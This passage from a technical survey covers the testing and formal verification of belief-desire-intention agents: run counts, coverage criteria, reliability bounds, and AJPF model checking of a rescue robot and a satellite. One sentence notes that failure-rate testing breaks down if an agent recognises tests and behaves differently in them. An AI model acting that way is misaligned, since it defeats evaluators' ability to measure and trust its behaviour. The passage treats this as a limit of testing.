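Each term of the sum counts the runs in which i − 1 plans fail and the next succeeds. The fraction is the number of ways to choose i of the j plans when order matters. The goal fails only if all j plans fail, which can happen in j! orders.

A plan succeeds only if all its sub-goals do, and it fails at the first action or sub-goal that fails:

S(p) = S(g)^k

F(p) = ℓ + (F(g) + ℓ × S(g)) × (1 + S(g) + … + S(g)^(k−1))

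Here g stands for the plan's sub-goals, which are one level further down. Plans at the lowest level have no sub-goals, so they have S = 1 and F = ℓ. Starting from those values, one can work up to the top goal.

The table gives results for ℓ = 1. The last column shows the largest possible number of paths through an ordinary program with as many statements as the agent has actions.

| j, k, d | Goals | Actions | Successful / failing runs without retrying | Successful / failing runs with retrying | Ordinary program, at most |
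|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 / 614 | 6.3 × 10¹² / 1.8 × 10¹³ | 7.0 × 10⁹ |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1.6 × 10⁶ / 6.3 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ / 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.1 × 10¹² / 6.5 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁵⁷ / 7.2 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹²³ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ / 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹⁸⁴ / 7.8 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁹⁹ |

Winikoff and Cranefield expected the number of possible runs to grow with the size of the agent, but they were surprised by the effect of failure handling. In the smallest example, it raises the number of successful runs from 128 to more than six trillion.

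The ordinary programs in this comparison consist of sequences and either-or choices, without loops. With m statements, where m is a multiple of three, such a program has at most 3^(m/3) paths. Few programs come close to the maximum. Among all possible programs with seven statements, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is about 4.4. The agents that retry exceed even the maximum in every row. Without retrying, all four agents have far fewer paths than the maximum, so their choice of plans alone does not make them harder to test by this measure.

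To check the model, Winikoff and Cranefield programmed two small examples in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and forced it through every possible choice. It produced exactly the 6 and 162 runs they had predicted. Real agents are less regular than the ones in the model, so they also analysed the published structure of a business-process application at the carmaker Daimler, which has 57 goals. With retrying, it has about 1.6 × 10¹² runs if each plan has one action, and about 1.3 × 10²¹ if each has four. Comparable regular agents have more runs, partly because this application has plans only at the lowest level, but it still has far too many to test. Its developers had reported that they struggled to find context conditions that led to correct execution in all of their test scenarios.

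Many of these runs contain an absurd number of failures, but excluding them still leaves too many runs to test. For the agent with 91 goals, Winikoff and Cranefield counted only runs in which at most a tenth of the actions fail, and about 10⁴⁸ remained.

Retrying also makes the agent more reliable, as its designers intended. If each action of the 91-goal agent fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, the agent misses its top goal 72% of the time without retrying and 0.81% of the time with it. More of the agent's possible runs fail than succeed, but the failing ones rarely occur. A tester who runs the agent many times will therefore see few failures and learn little about how it behaves when it fails. Switching off retrying would make the agent easier to test but much less useful.

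Winikoff and Cranefield doubt that testing each sub-goal separately would suffice, because it is hard to reproduce every situation in which the agent might pursue the sub-goal. For example, a test of the bicycle plan that always starts beside the bicycle would not reveal what happens when the agent adopts the plan at the station.

### Covering edges instead of paths

"All paths" may be too strict a criterion. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016), Winikoff calculated how many tests the same agents need under "all edges", and extended the analysis in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017).

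| Goals | Agent, 2016 count | Agent, 2017 count | Ordinary program, at most | Ordinary program with exception handlers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 91 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 259 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 157 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The later counts are higher. Winikoff's equations produce the 141 in the first row if a goal can also fail because none of its remaining plans is applicable, which the 78 does not count. Either way, an automated test system could run this many tests. Failure handling also has much less effect on these counts. According to Winikoff, disabling it does not significantly reduce the number of tests that "all edges" requires.

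The last column compares agents with ordinary programs when about 1% of statements are exception handlers, which are pieces of code that run when something goes wrong. Agents still need more tests in three of the four cases, but an ordinary program the same size as the 259-goal agent may need over four times as many tests as the agent.

Winikoff's 2016 equations give 37 tests for the go-home agent instead of 165. The equations count each order in which the agent can try its plans as a separate part of the program, and the calculation works backwards from the last plan.

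1. With one plan left, the tests must cover its success and each way in which it can fail. That takes 5 tests for the train, 2 for the bicycle and 5 for the bus.
2. With the bicycle and the bus left, suppose the agent tries the bicycle first. One test covers its success, and 5 cover its failure followed by each outcome of the bus plan. If the agent tries the bus first, one test covers its success and 4 cover its failures. Those 4 can also cover both outcomes of the bicycle plan that follows. The total is 6 + 5 = 11. The train and the bicycle also need 11 tests, and the train and the bus need 12.
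3. With all three plans left, starting with the train takes 1 + 11 = 12 tests, starting with the bus takes 12, and starting with the bicycle takes 1 + 12 = 13. The total is 37.

"All edges" needs fewer tests than "all paths" because one test can cover both a way of failing and a way of continuing. If the agent starts with the train and the plan fails, it can fail in four ways, and the run can then continue in 15 ways. "All paths" requires a test for each of the 60 combinations. "All edges" requires each failure and each later branch to appear in at least one test, which takes 11 tests in total.

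Whether the missing combinations matter depends on how much the agent's past affects its behaviour. Suppose that when the agent misses the train, it still believes it is on board. The belief does no harm until the agent tries to catch a bus, when it concludes that it is already travelling and stands still at the bus stop. A set of 37 tests can cover every edge and miss this fault, because no test has to combine a missed train with buses that are running. The set may include missed trains followed by a successful bicycle ride or a bus strike, and successful bus journeys after some other failure.

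Winikoff acknowledges this limitation, describing "all edges" as a minimum even for ordinary software and noting that "all paths" may suit agents better because an agent's history affects its behavior. Passing tests that cover all edges is therefore good evidence that no plan or fallback is broken in every situation, but weak evidence about faults that appear only after a particular sequence of events.

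### Estimating a failure rate

Statistical testing estimates how often the agent will fail in use, instead of choosing which paths to cover. The tester draws situations at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, and counts the failures. The number of trials needed does not depend on the number of paths, so an agent with 10¹⁸ possible paths needs no more trials than one with 165. The tester does not need to see inside the agent, so the method also applies to language-model agents.

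The original analyses concern software in aircraft and other critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a program that fails with the same probability p on every input. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

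(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above this bound, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A hundred successful trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

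A failure rate of one in a million decisions may still be too high. An agent with that rate that makes 1,000 decisions a day has about a 31% chance of failing at least once within a year. Butler and Finelli considered a much stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in about 10¹⁰ hours on average, so testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

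Simulation can help with more modest targets. Three million trials take three and a half days in simulation at a tenth of a second each, but nearly six years in the real world at one a minute. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that faster testing can help with systems that receive inputs infrequently. An agent that makes only the large choices and leaves steering to an autopilot may be such a system. But Butler and Finelli also point out that somebody or something must decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

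Judging answers is particularly hard for agents, because a checker that sees only the actions and not the beliefs behind them may miss bad decisions that happened to turn out well. If the checker detects only half of all failures, n tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the failure rate is constant. A million decisions in one long run are not independent trials, because a false belief formed early can affect everything that follows. It is safer to treat each complete run as a single trial, with a fresh start and randomly drawn conditions. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes during a mission, the tester has to estimate it separately for each point in time, which requires even more testing.

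Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed beforehand with the test results. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a program runs for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

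t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer can be 95% confident only that it will last about another 53 hours.

Stronger prior beliefs would support stronger claims, but they need their own justification. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but only a thousand hours of testing are possible. Before testing starts, the observer must already essentially believe that the system meets this goal. Littlewood and Strigini looked for justification in the developers' record, in proofs and in combinations of evidence, and concluded that these help but cannot make up a difference of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and what is required.

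Repairs cause a further problem, because trials run before a repair tested a different program. If an agent fails on trial 2,000,000 and a programmer corrects the fault, a cautious tester starts counting again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except a long period of operation without failures.

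### When test situations differ from those in use

The most fragile assumption is that the tests resemble real use. A failure rate belongs to an agent and a mix of situations together. If q(s) is how often situation s occurs and f(s) is the chance that the agent fails in it, then

p = Σ q(s) × f(s)

with the sum taken over all situations. Change the frequencies q and the failure rate changes, even though the agent is exactly the same.

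The go-home agent stands still at the bus stop after missing a train. If the simulator never makes the agent miss one, three million simulated journeys produce no failures, and the calculation gives a bound of one in a million. In a city where the agent misses a train and turns to the bus on one journey in 200, it fails on one journey in 200, which is 5,000 times the bound even though the arithmetic was correct. Another ten million journeys in the same simulator would tighten the bound without revealing the fault.

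A tester can allow for a limited difference between the tests and actual use if the tester knows how large it is. If every situation is at most ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, so a bound of 3/n becomes 30/n. But no multiplier covers a situation that never occurs in the tests. To be sure that no situation is missing, the tester would need a complete description of the agent's surroundings, which is seldom available.

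Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and that they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They did report industrial cases in which developers had achieved representative testing and later operation had confirmed the predictions. Representative testing is easier for a telephone exchange with years of recorded traffic than for a rescue robot that will enter a building its developers have never seen.

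The agent's own choices can also change how often it meets each situation. An agent that prefers trains will wait on more platforms than one that prefers bicycles, so recordings of the second agent's journeys are a poor sample for testing the first. The method fails altogether if an agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because trials then no longer measure what the agent does in use.

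Testers often add dangerous situations on purpose, such as a missed train on every second journey. This is a good way to find faults, and it would probably have exposed the one at the bus stop. But testers can then work out a failure rate for ordinary use only if they know how common each situation is and weight the results accordingly. Those frequencies are usually hardest to obtain for rare dangers.

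## Checking every decision of an agent whose goals are written in code

A model checker can sometimes cover all of an agent's possible runs, even when there are 10¹⁸ of them, too many to test individually. It stores each state that the program reaches and never explores the same state twice, because two runs that reach the same state have the same possible futures. Take a program that answers ten yes-or-no questions in a row and remembers only how many times it has answered yes. It has 1,024 possible runs, but after k questions it can be in only k + 1 different states, so the checker visits just 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 states. If the program remembers every answer, different sequences of answers never lead to the same state, and the checker has to visit 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 states.

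Whether an exhaustive check is feasible depends on how much the agent can perceive and remember, not on the number of runs. The number of states must also be finite, and it may not be if the agent invents new plans.

### From the program to a counterexample

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* sets out a procedure for checking the part of a system that makes the decisions. Louise Dennis, who co-wrote it, illustrates the procedure with a small agent in a later paper of her own, *Verifying autonomous systems*, which has the same title as the 2013 article. The agent controls a vehicle and has two plans, which are to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to be checked is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle.

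1. Isolate the decision-maker. The verifier keeps the agent's program and removes the cameras, the software that recognises obstacles, and the motors. Only the two plans remain.
2. List every percept and message that the agent can receive. This agent has two percepts, "obstacle" and "path", and receives no messages.
3. Supply them in all combinations. There are four: neither, an obstacle alone, a path alone, and both.
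4. Explore every run. With neither percept, no plan applies. With one, the agent stops or follows the path. With both, the two plans compete, and the result depends on which has priority.
5. If the property fails, read the counterexample. Suppose that the programmer gave priority to the wrong plan. The counterexample is then a single step in which the agent perceives an obstacle and a path, and follows the path.

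Dennis reports that the errors she and her colleagues find are typically of this kind, where the program has the wrong priorities or the wrong behaviour when several things happen at once.

A counterexample does not always mean that the program is wrong. The combination of percepts may be impossible in practice, in which case the verifier can exclude it and record the exclusion as an environment assumption. The property may also be too strict. It is not always obvious which of these explanations is right, as one of Dennis's other examples shows. A cruise-control agent has four possible percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The property is

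□(B safe ⇒ □◊(B safe ∨ B braking))

Once the car has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. According to Dennis, the property needs this first condition to exclude runs in which the car never believes that it is safe, because the agent brakes only when it loses that belief. Without the condition, a car that starts too close to the vehicle in front and stays too close would be a counterexample. The plans printed in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* stop such a car from accelerating, but make it brake only if the driver does. One could reasonably treat this as a fault in the program instead of narrowing the property.

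### How AJPF explores an agent program

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a program model checker. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that it checks the code the agent will run, and does so before operation, so the check does not slow the agent down. Checking a separate model instead would also require showing that the model and the program behave alike.

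AJPF works on agents written in Gwendolen and several other BDI languages. A Gwendolen program consists of beliefs, goals and plans. An interpreter written in Java reads them and carries out the agent's decision cycle. AJPF builds on Java PathFinder, a virtual machine that executes Java programs and can save a program's state at any point, then return to it later to try a different continuation. AJPF adds access to the interpreter's records of what the agent believes, wants, intends and has done, so that it can evaluate operators such as B and I.

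The percepts come from another small Java program, the verification environment, which replaces the sensors and the outside world. When the agent requests percepts, this program chooses at random whether to supply each one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain that when AJPF encounters a random choice, it explores both outcomes. It does not take probabilities into account, so it checks a coincidence that might occur once in a million missions as thoroughly as an everyday event.

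AJPF checks the property as it explores the program. It converts the negation of the property into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records how far a violation has progressed. To refute "the agent eventually believes that it has arrived", for example, AJPF looks for a loop that the program could repeat forever without the agent forming that belief. Each state of the search pairs a program state with an automaton state, so the number of states depends on the property as well as on the agent, and long properties can make a check require much more computation.

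### The search-and-rescue robot

The robot that looks for survivors in a collapsed building is one of the worked examples in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. It searches a grid of 3 × 3 squares and can detect a person only in the square where it is. Its goal is to reach a state in which it believes that it can leave. These are its main plans in plain words:

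| What the robot believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It has not entered the grid yet | Choose an unchecked square and move there |
| It sees nobody here, and other squares are unchecked | Mark this square as empty and move to an unchecked one |
| It sees nobody here, and no other square is unchecked | Mark this square as empty |
| It sees a person here | Conclude that it has found someone |
| The whole area is empty | Conclude that it can leave |

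Another plan makes the robot send the person's position to a second robot, which lifts rubble. The first robot also has a rule for concluding that the whole area is empty, which applies only when it has marked every square on its list as empty.

The property is the one from earlier, that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

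The robot's only relevant percept is whether it sees a person. It cannot infer this on its own, so if the verification environment never supplied the percept, verification would not cover the robot's response to survivors.

To keep the count simple, suppose the robot looks once in each square and always visits the squares in the same order. At the first square, the check splits into two branches. In one, the robot sees a person, concludes that it has found someone and stops searching. In the other, it marks the square as empty and moves to the second square, where the check splits again. Nine squares give ten possible runs: nine in which the robot finds a person, one for each square, and one in which it finds nobody. There are ten runs rather than 2⁹ = 512 because the first sighting ends the run. The actual check has to cover more runs, since the interpreter requests percepts repeatedly and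 a person may seem to appear and disappear between looks.

AJPF confirmed the property. If a programmer had mistakenly written a plan that let the robot leave whenever it saw nobody in its current square, AJPF would have returned a short counterexample in which the robot enters the first square, sees nobody, and concludes that it can leave while eight squares are still unchecked.

The result depends on the robot's initial beliefs. A robot with a blank list of squares would immediately believe that the area is empty, because the list contains no unmarked squares. It would leave without searching, and the property would hold. A check that starts with all nine squares on the list never reaches this case.

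The robot's final belief also has two names, "leave" in the printed program and "can_leave" in the printed formula. This is probably only a matter of presentation, but if the files the researchers checked had contained the same mismatch, the property would have held vacuously.

### Checking a satellite

The researchers wrote the rescue robot to illustrate their method. The satellite agent in the same study is a harder case because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. The satellites fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Each has thrusters along three axes (x, y and z), and each thruster has two fuel lines. If a line breaks, the agent switches to the other. If it cannot repair the thruster, it abandons the manoeuvre and informs the formation's leader.

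A separate piece of software, the abstraction engine, converts measurements into facts for the agent. When the fuel pressure in a thruster drops below 1, the engine reports that the thruster is broken. The researchers could easily list the percepts by noting every fact that the engine's code could add or remove. There were four kinds: the satellite is close to a given position, a given thruster is broken, a thruster is using a given fuel line, and a plan for reaching a given position is available. To list the messages, they read the other agents' code to see what each could send.

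Flight plan names were a difficult input because the control software generates them and there is no fixed list of possible names. The agent only passes each name on without examining it, so the researchers replaced every name with the placeholder "plan". They also assumed that reasoning takes no time and that percepts change only when the agent acts. These assumptions remove many states, but they also exclude cases such as a thruster that breaks while the agent is still choosing what to do.

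The table shows three of the checks, which ran on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The number of combinations is based on the assumption that each input may be present or absent.

| Thrusters that can fail | Possible percepts | Combinations at each action | What the researchers proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | If planning works and plans succeed, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
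| x | 4 | 16 | The same, if changing the fuel line also works and a broken thruster never forces the agent to give up | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| x, y and z | 8 | 256 | If planning works, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

These figures do not isolate the effect of adding thrusters, because the property for three thrusters is much weaker than the one for a single thruster. The satellite satisfies the weaker property as soon as it notices any breakage, whatever it does next. The researchers wanted to prove the stronger property for all three thrusters, but the extra conditions made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. They therefore did not prove that the satellite reaches its position after a failure of the y or z thruster, or after two failures at once.

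#### Faults that testing had missed

The satellite software had already been tested extensively. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures at chosen moments, and in a laboratory, people pushed physical model satellites off course by hand. Model checking still found situations that the agent's plans did not cover. In one, the agent learned that a thruster had just broken after it had already given up because of a thruster failure. In another, a thruster reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it.

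The programmers added plans for both cases. In the final code, an agent that has already given up withdraws its belief that the thruster is fixed, and an agent whose repaired thruster fails again gives up the manoeuvre.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another fault, which can occur after a broken fuel line has knocked a satellite off its path. The agent has to repair the thruster and then calculate a new route. If the satellite received a message to move to a different position during this process, the agent could end up trying to reach two places at once. The researchers found this fault, among others, when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always eventually get back to its path.

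In all three cases, new information arrives while the agent is still dealing with an earlier problem or has just finished. A tester using a gremlin has to think of the right moment to cause a problem, whereas the model checker tries every moment at which the percepts can change. Such timing may be realistic, since a thruster whose fuel pressure hovers around the threshold could easily report that it is broken, then working, then broken again.

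### Why the cost grows so quickly

With n yes-or-no percepts, there are 2ⁿ combinations at each action. After k actions, the number of possible input sequences is

(2ⁿ)ᵏ = 2ⁿᵏ

Ten percepts that can each be true or false give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations over three actions. The satellite has 25 possible inputs: two for each of eight positions, one for each of three thrusters that can break, and one for each of the two fuel lines on each thruster. If these could all be true or false independently, there would be about 33.5 million combinations at every action. The researchers kept the number down by considering only the middle position in the formation for most of their checks.

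Percepts with more than two values add further combinations to check. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) uses AJPF to check an agent that drives a taxi on a grid. When obstacles block three directions and a collision is unavoidable, the agent should choose the obstacle that will cause the least damage to the taxi. Each obstacle has one of three damage levels, so there are 3³ = 27 arrangements for this decision. Fernandes and colleagues verified that the agent chooses low damage if it can, and moderate damage if low is unavailable. The proof gives no assurance about pedestrians, because the damage levels refer to the taxi.

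The checker has fewer states to explore than these counts suggest, because many input sequences lead to the same state. The satellite check with 256 combinations at each action needed 16,609 states rather than millions. But each state is slow to check, because AJPF executes the interpreter's Java code for every step of the agent's reasoning. The three satellite checks took between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds per state on average.

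A faster computer helps only a little. If the work grows with the number of input sequences, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more percepts for a single action, but only about three more over three actions.

### Reducing the cost

The simplest remedy is to supply fewer combinations of percepts. Dennis describes testing this on the cruise-control agent, whose four percepts give 16 combinations. She and her colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which left ten combinations. This reduced the check of the braking property from 4,906 states to 1,677, and its running time from 32 minutes 17 seconds to 8 minutes 22 seconds.

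The resulting proof covers only drivers who behave as assumed. The original program overrode a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. When the researchers removed this override, the program no longer satisfied the property in general, but it still passed the restricted check, which assumed that the driver never accelerated dangerously. Even combinations of inputs that seem physically impossible may be worth checking. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* mentions that a broken sensor could report that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. If the verifier excludes such cases, a run-time monitor can at least raise an alarm when one occurs.

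#### Checking agents separately

Systems with several agents offer a larger saving. If two robots have 1,000 states each, the pair may have up to a million joint states, but checking the robots one at a time involves only 2,000. The researchers did this with the searching robot, s, and the lifting robot, l. In slightly simplified form, they showed that

□(B_s found ⇒ ◊B_s sent)

□(B_l received ⇒ ◊B_l free)

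If the searcher believes that it has found someone, it eventually believes that it has sent a message. If the lifter believes that it has received such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free. To connect the two results, one needs the assumption that every message arrives:

□(B_s sent ⇒ ◊B_l received)

It follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes the person is free. An automatic logic prover can do this last step, replacing a search through the joint states.

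The result of this method depends on which messages are assumed to be possible. In the satellite study, the researchers took the list of possible messages from the satellites' own code. They state that their results therefore do not cover corrupted messages or messages from unknown agents.

It is also easy to overlook a condition when joining two proofs. Dennis gives the example of a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven leader. With AJPF, she and her colleagues proved that a vehicle that never believes it has received confirmation from the leader never starts to join the platoon. With UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with time limits, they proved that if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the neighbouring vehicle has made room. Dennis concludes that no vehicle starts to join unless there is room. But this also requires that a vehicle believes it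 has received confirmation only if it has. A forged or misread message could make a vehicle start to join when there is no room, even though both proofs are correct.

The researchers needed a second tool, UPPAAL, because AJPF's property language cannot express time limits. To keep the UPPAAL check manageable, they ran it on simplified versions of the agents instead of the actual programs. These versions lacked, among other things, the code for handling unrequested agreements.

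#### Keeping the decision-maker small

A smaller agent has fewer plans and usually fewer percepts. This matters because proof does not scale as well as readability, Fisher told MIRI: rules stay readable as their number grows, but proving things about them gets harder. Asked about an agent with 100,000 rules, he hoped the symbolic language would reduce them to 1,000 or even 100. He thought verifying very large agents would probably be infeasible.

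The difference makes sense, because a person can read one rule at a time, while a model checker has to explore how the rules interact. An inspector might understand every plan of a large agent and still not know what happens when 20 of them compete. The satellite's missing plans were a small example of this problem.

Making the agent smaller moves decisions it used to make into software that the check does not cover. The cruise-control agent, for example, only has to look up whether it is safe to accelerate. Another program works this out from speeds, distances and braking power, and the proof relies on that program being correct. In the satellite, the abstraction engine decides when a thruster counts as broken. If a developer moves every difficult judgement out of the agent, the proof will be quick but will cover very little of what matters.

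### Calculating probabilities

AJPF can show that a violation is possible but not how likely it is, which is a serious limitation because no sensor is perfect. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, the researchers say they would like to prove, for example, that an agent whose sensors and actions are each 98% reliable has a 97% chance of never believing that it is in a bad state.

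Probabilistic model checking produces such figures by attaching a probability to each change of state. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) applies it to a simplified kind of BDI agent, using a mine-hunting vessel as the example. The agent has ten plans and four percepts, and the programmer specifies the probability of each percept and each result of an action. In rough seas, for instance, the vessel asks its operators for instructions, and there is a 0.6 probability that they tell it to continue and a 0.4 probability that they tell it to abort.

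When the vessel has missed part of an area, the agent may return at once or wait until the end of the mission. The model allows both. Izzo and colleagues computed that the lowest probability, over all such choices, of the vessel completing its mission within 100 steps was 0.6357. The model had 270,268 states, and an ordinary laptop took 38 seconds to build it and 1.9 seconds to compute the probability. In a second version, the researchers gave every plan a different triggering condition, which left no choices open. That model had 157,072 states and gave a probability of 0.6389.

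This is about 7,000 states per second, compared with between three and seven for AJPF in the satellite checks. The comparison is imperfect because the states contain different things. Izzo and colleagues also designed their agent to be easy to check. It treats goals as beliefs, and in each cycle it handles every new event and advances every active plan, so the model has to record less information. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker they used, checks a model that a script translates from the agent's program, rather than running the program itself. A mistake in the translation could invalidate the result. AJPF can also export models to PRISM, but generating them first is the slow part.

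The probability of 0.6357 is a poor measure of whether the agent decides well. If the operators ordered it to abort more often, the figure would presumably fall, even though the agent would behave exactly as before. It is better to check the decisions directly. Izzo and colleagues suggest computing the highest probability that an agent ever carries out "go left" and "go right" at the same time. A result of zero is as informative as an ordinary proof about the model, provided that every percept that could occur has a probability above zero.

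Requirements that combine probabilities with beliefs and intentions are harder to verify. Fisher told MIRI in 2014 that he would like to verify, for instance, that a robot is at least 80% likely to believe that it has received a request and to intend to reply within 30 seconds. At the time, he and his colleagues could verify either an agent's beliefs and intentions or its probabilities, but not both.

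### Proving a property without a search

Theorem proving derives a property from the rules of the program by logical steps, without visiting its states one by one. Suppose that the rescue robot concludes that it can leave only after it has come to believe that it has found someone or that the area is empty, and that no plan ever withdraws either of these beliefs. The property holds at the start because the robot does not yet believe that it can leave. No later step can break it, because the robot comes to believe that it can leave only when it already holds one of the other two beliefs, which it never loses. The argument does not depend on the size of the grid, so it also applies to a grid of 300 × 300 squares, while AJPF's result covers only the 3 × 3 grid that it explored.

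The same generality is useful for physical movement, where speeds and distances can take infinitely many values. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* describes earlier work by Loos, Platzer and Nistor on cars with adaptive cruise control. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete choices with continuous motion. They began with two cars in one lane and worked up to any number of cars on a motorway with any number of lanes.

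Such proofs usually take a long time and require highly skilled people, although KeYmaera can solve some of the smaller steps automatically. When an attempt fails, the user often cannot tell whether the property is false or the proof needs another idea. A model checker would return a counterexample if the property were false. KeYmaera's language is also too basic to describe complicated decisions conveniently. Loos, Platzer and Nistor left most of the driver's decisions open, so a car that is far enough behind the one in front may accelerate or brake at any rate that its engine and brakes allow.

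The two methods can therefore cover different parts of the verification. The researchers wrote two versions of a Gwendolen agent. The first tries to reach the speed limit, and the second also overtakes and returns to the left-hand lane, as the UK's Highway Code requires. They used AJPF to show that the first version accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, and that the second changes lanes only when it believes this is safe. The agent thus stays within the limits that the KeYmaera proof sets for a car's decisions, as long as its beliefs about what is safe are correct.

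## From correct decisions to safe outcomes

A proof that an agent decides well concerns only its program. Any conclusion about survivors or cars also requires premises about sensors, motors and other people. Logic can establish what follows from these premises, but evidence that each one is true has to come from measurement, and for some of them nobody can give a firm answer.

### Turning a belief into a fact

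The rescue robot is a small enough case to follow in full. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* starts from a result that AJPF proved about the robot's program alone:

□¬B human ⇒ ◊B at(s), for every square s

If the robot never believes that it sees a person, then for each square of the grid it eventually believes that it is in that square. This result concerns only the robot's beliefs. Three assumptions about the environment were needed to show that at some moment the robot and the person are actually in the same square and the robot believes that it sees the person.

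| Assumption | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Correct sensors | At every moment, the robot believes that it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square |
| Correct movement | At every moment, the robot believes that it is in a square if and only if it is there |
| Stationary person | There is one square, p, in which the person always is |

The proof has two cases. Either the robot believes at some moment that it sees a person, or it never does. In the first case, because its sensors are correct, the robot and the person are in the same square, so the robot has found the person. In the second case, AJPF's result applies, and the robot eventually believes that it is in p. Because its movement is correct, it is in p at that moment, and so is the person. Its correct sensors would then make it believe that it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition that it never does, so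 only the first case is possible. An automatic logic prover confirmed the argument for the 3 × 3 grid.

The proof fails without the third assumption. For example, the robot might check squares 1 to 9 in order, row by row, and the survivor might crawl from square 9 up to square 6 while the robot is in square 8. The robot then finds square 9 empty, concludes that the whole area is empty and leaves, even though its sensors, motors and decisions were all correct. The step "and so is the person" no longer holds, because the robot and the survivor were both in square 6, but at different times.

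The proof needs to assume that there is some square in which the survivor always is, meaning that the survivor never leaves it. An engineer who changes the word order and writes that the survivor is always in some square has assumed almost nothing, because this is true even of a survivor who crawls from one square to another.

Stating the assumption openly does not make it true, and trapped people do sometimes move. (A run-time monitor can detect some broken assumptions, but probably not this one, since the robot cannot see the survivor move.)

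The other two assumptions are also stronger than they look. The assumption of "correct sensors" rules out false alarms as well as misses. A robot that mistakes a coat for a person would stop searching. The robot's printed program strictly violates "correct movement", because it records that the robot is in the next square before sending the command to move. This is harmless if the robot waits until it has arrived before it looks again. If it looks too soon, it may mark a square as empty without having seen it.

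### Turning measurements into beliefs

The satellite's abstraction engine reports a broken thruster when the fuel pressure in the outgoing line falls below 1. The engine also receives the pressure in both incoming lines and the thruster's current and voltage, but the printed rule does not use them. An electrical fault that left the outgoing pressure normal would therefore not change the agent's beliefs.

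No proof about the agent could reveal a badly chosen pressure threshold. AJPF checks the agent both with and without "broken", so the result is the same whether the engine reports a fault below a pressure of 1, 10 or 0.

A second rover, in Dennis's *Verifying autonomous systems*, shows how far correct decisions can go wrong in this way. One agent carries out route plans and watches the battery, another chooses targets, and a separate program plans routes. The requirement is that a rover that needs to recharge will move to the charger. Dennis splits it into properties of the parts:

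1. If the first agent believes that the battery is low and the current target is not the charger, it sends a recharge message.
2. If the second agent believes that a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the target.
3. Every route that the planner suggests includes the current target.
4. If the first agent believes that the charger is the target and has a plan to get there, it gives the order to follow the route.

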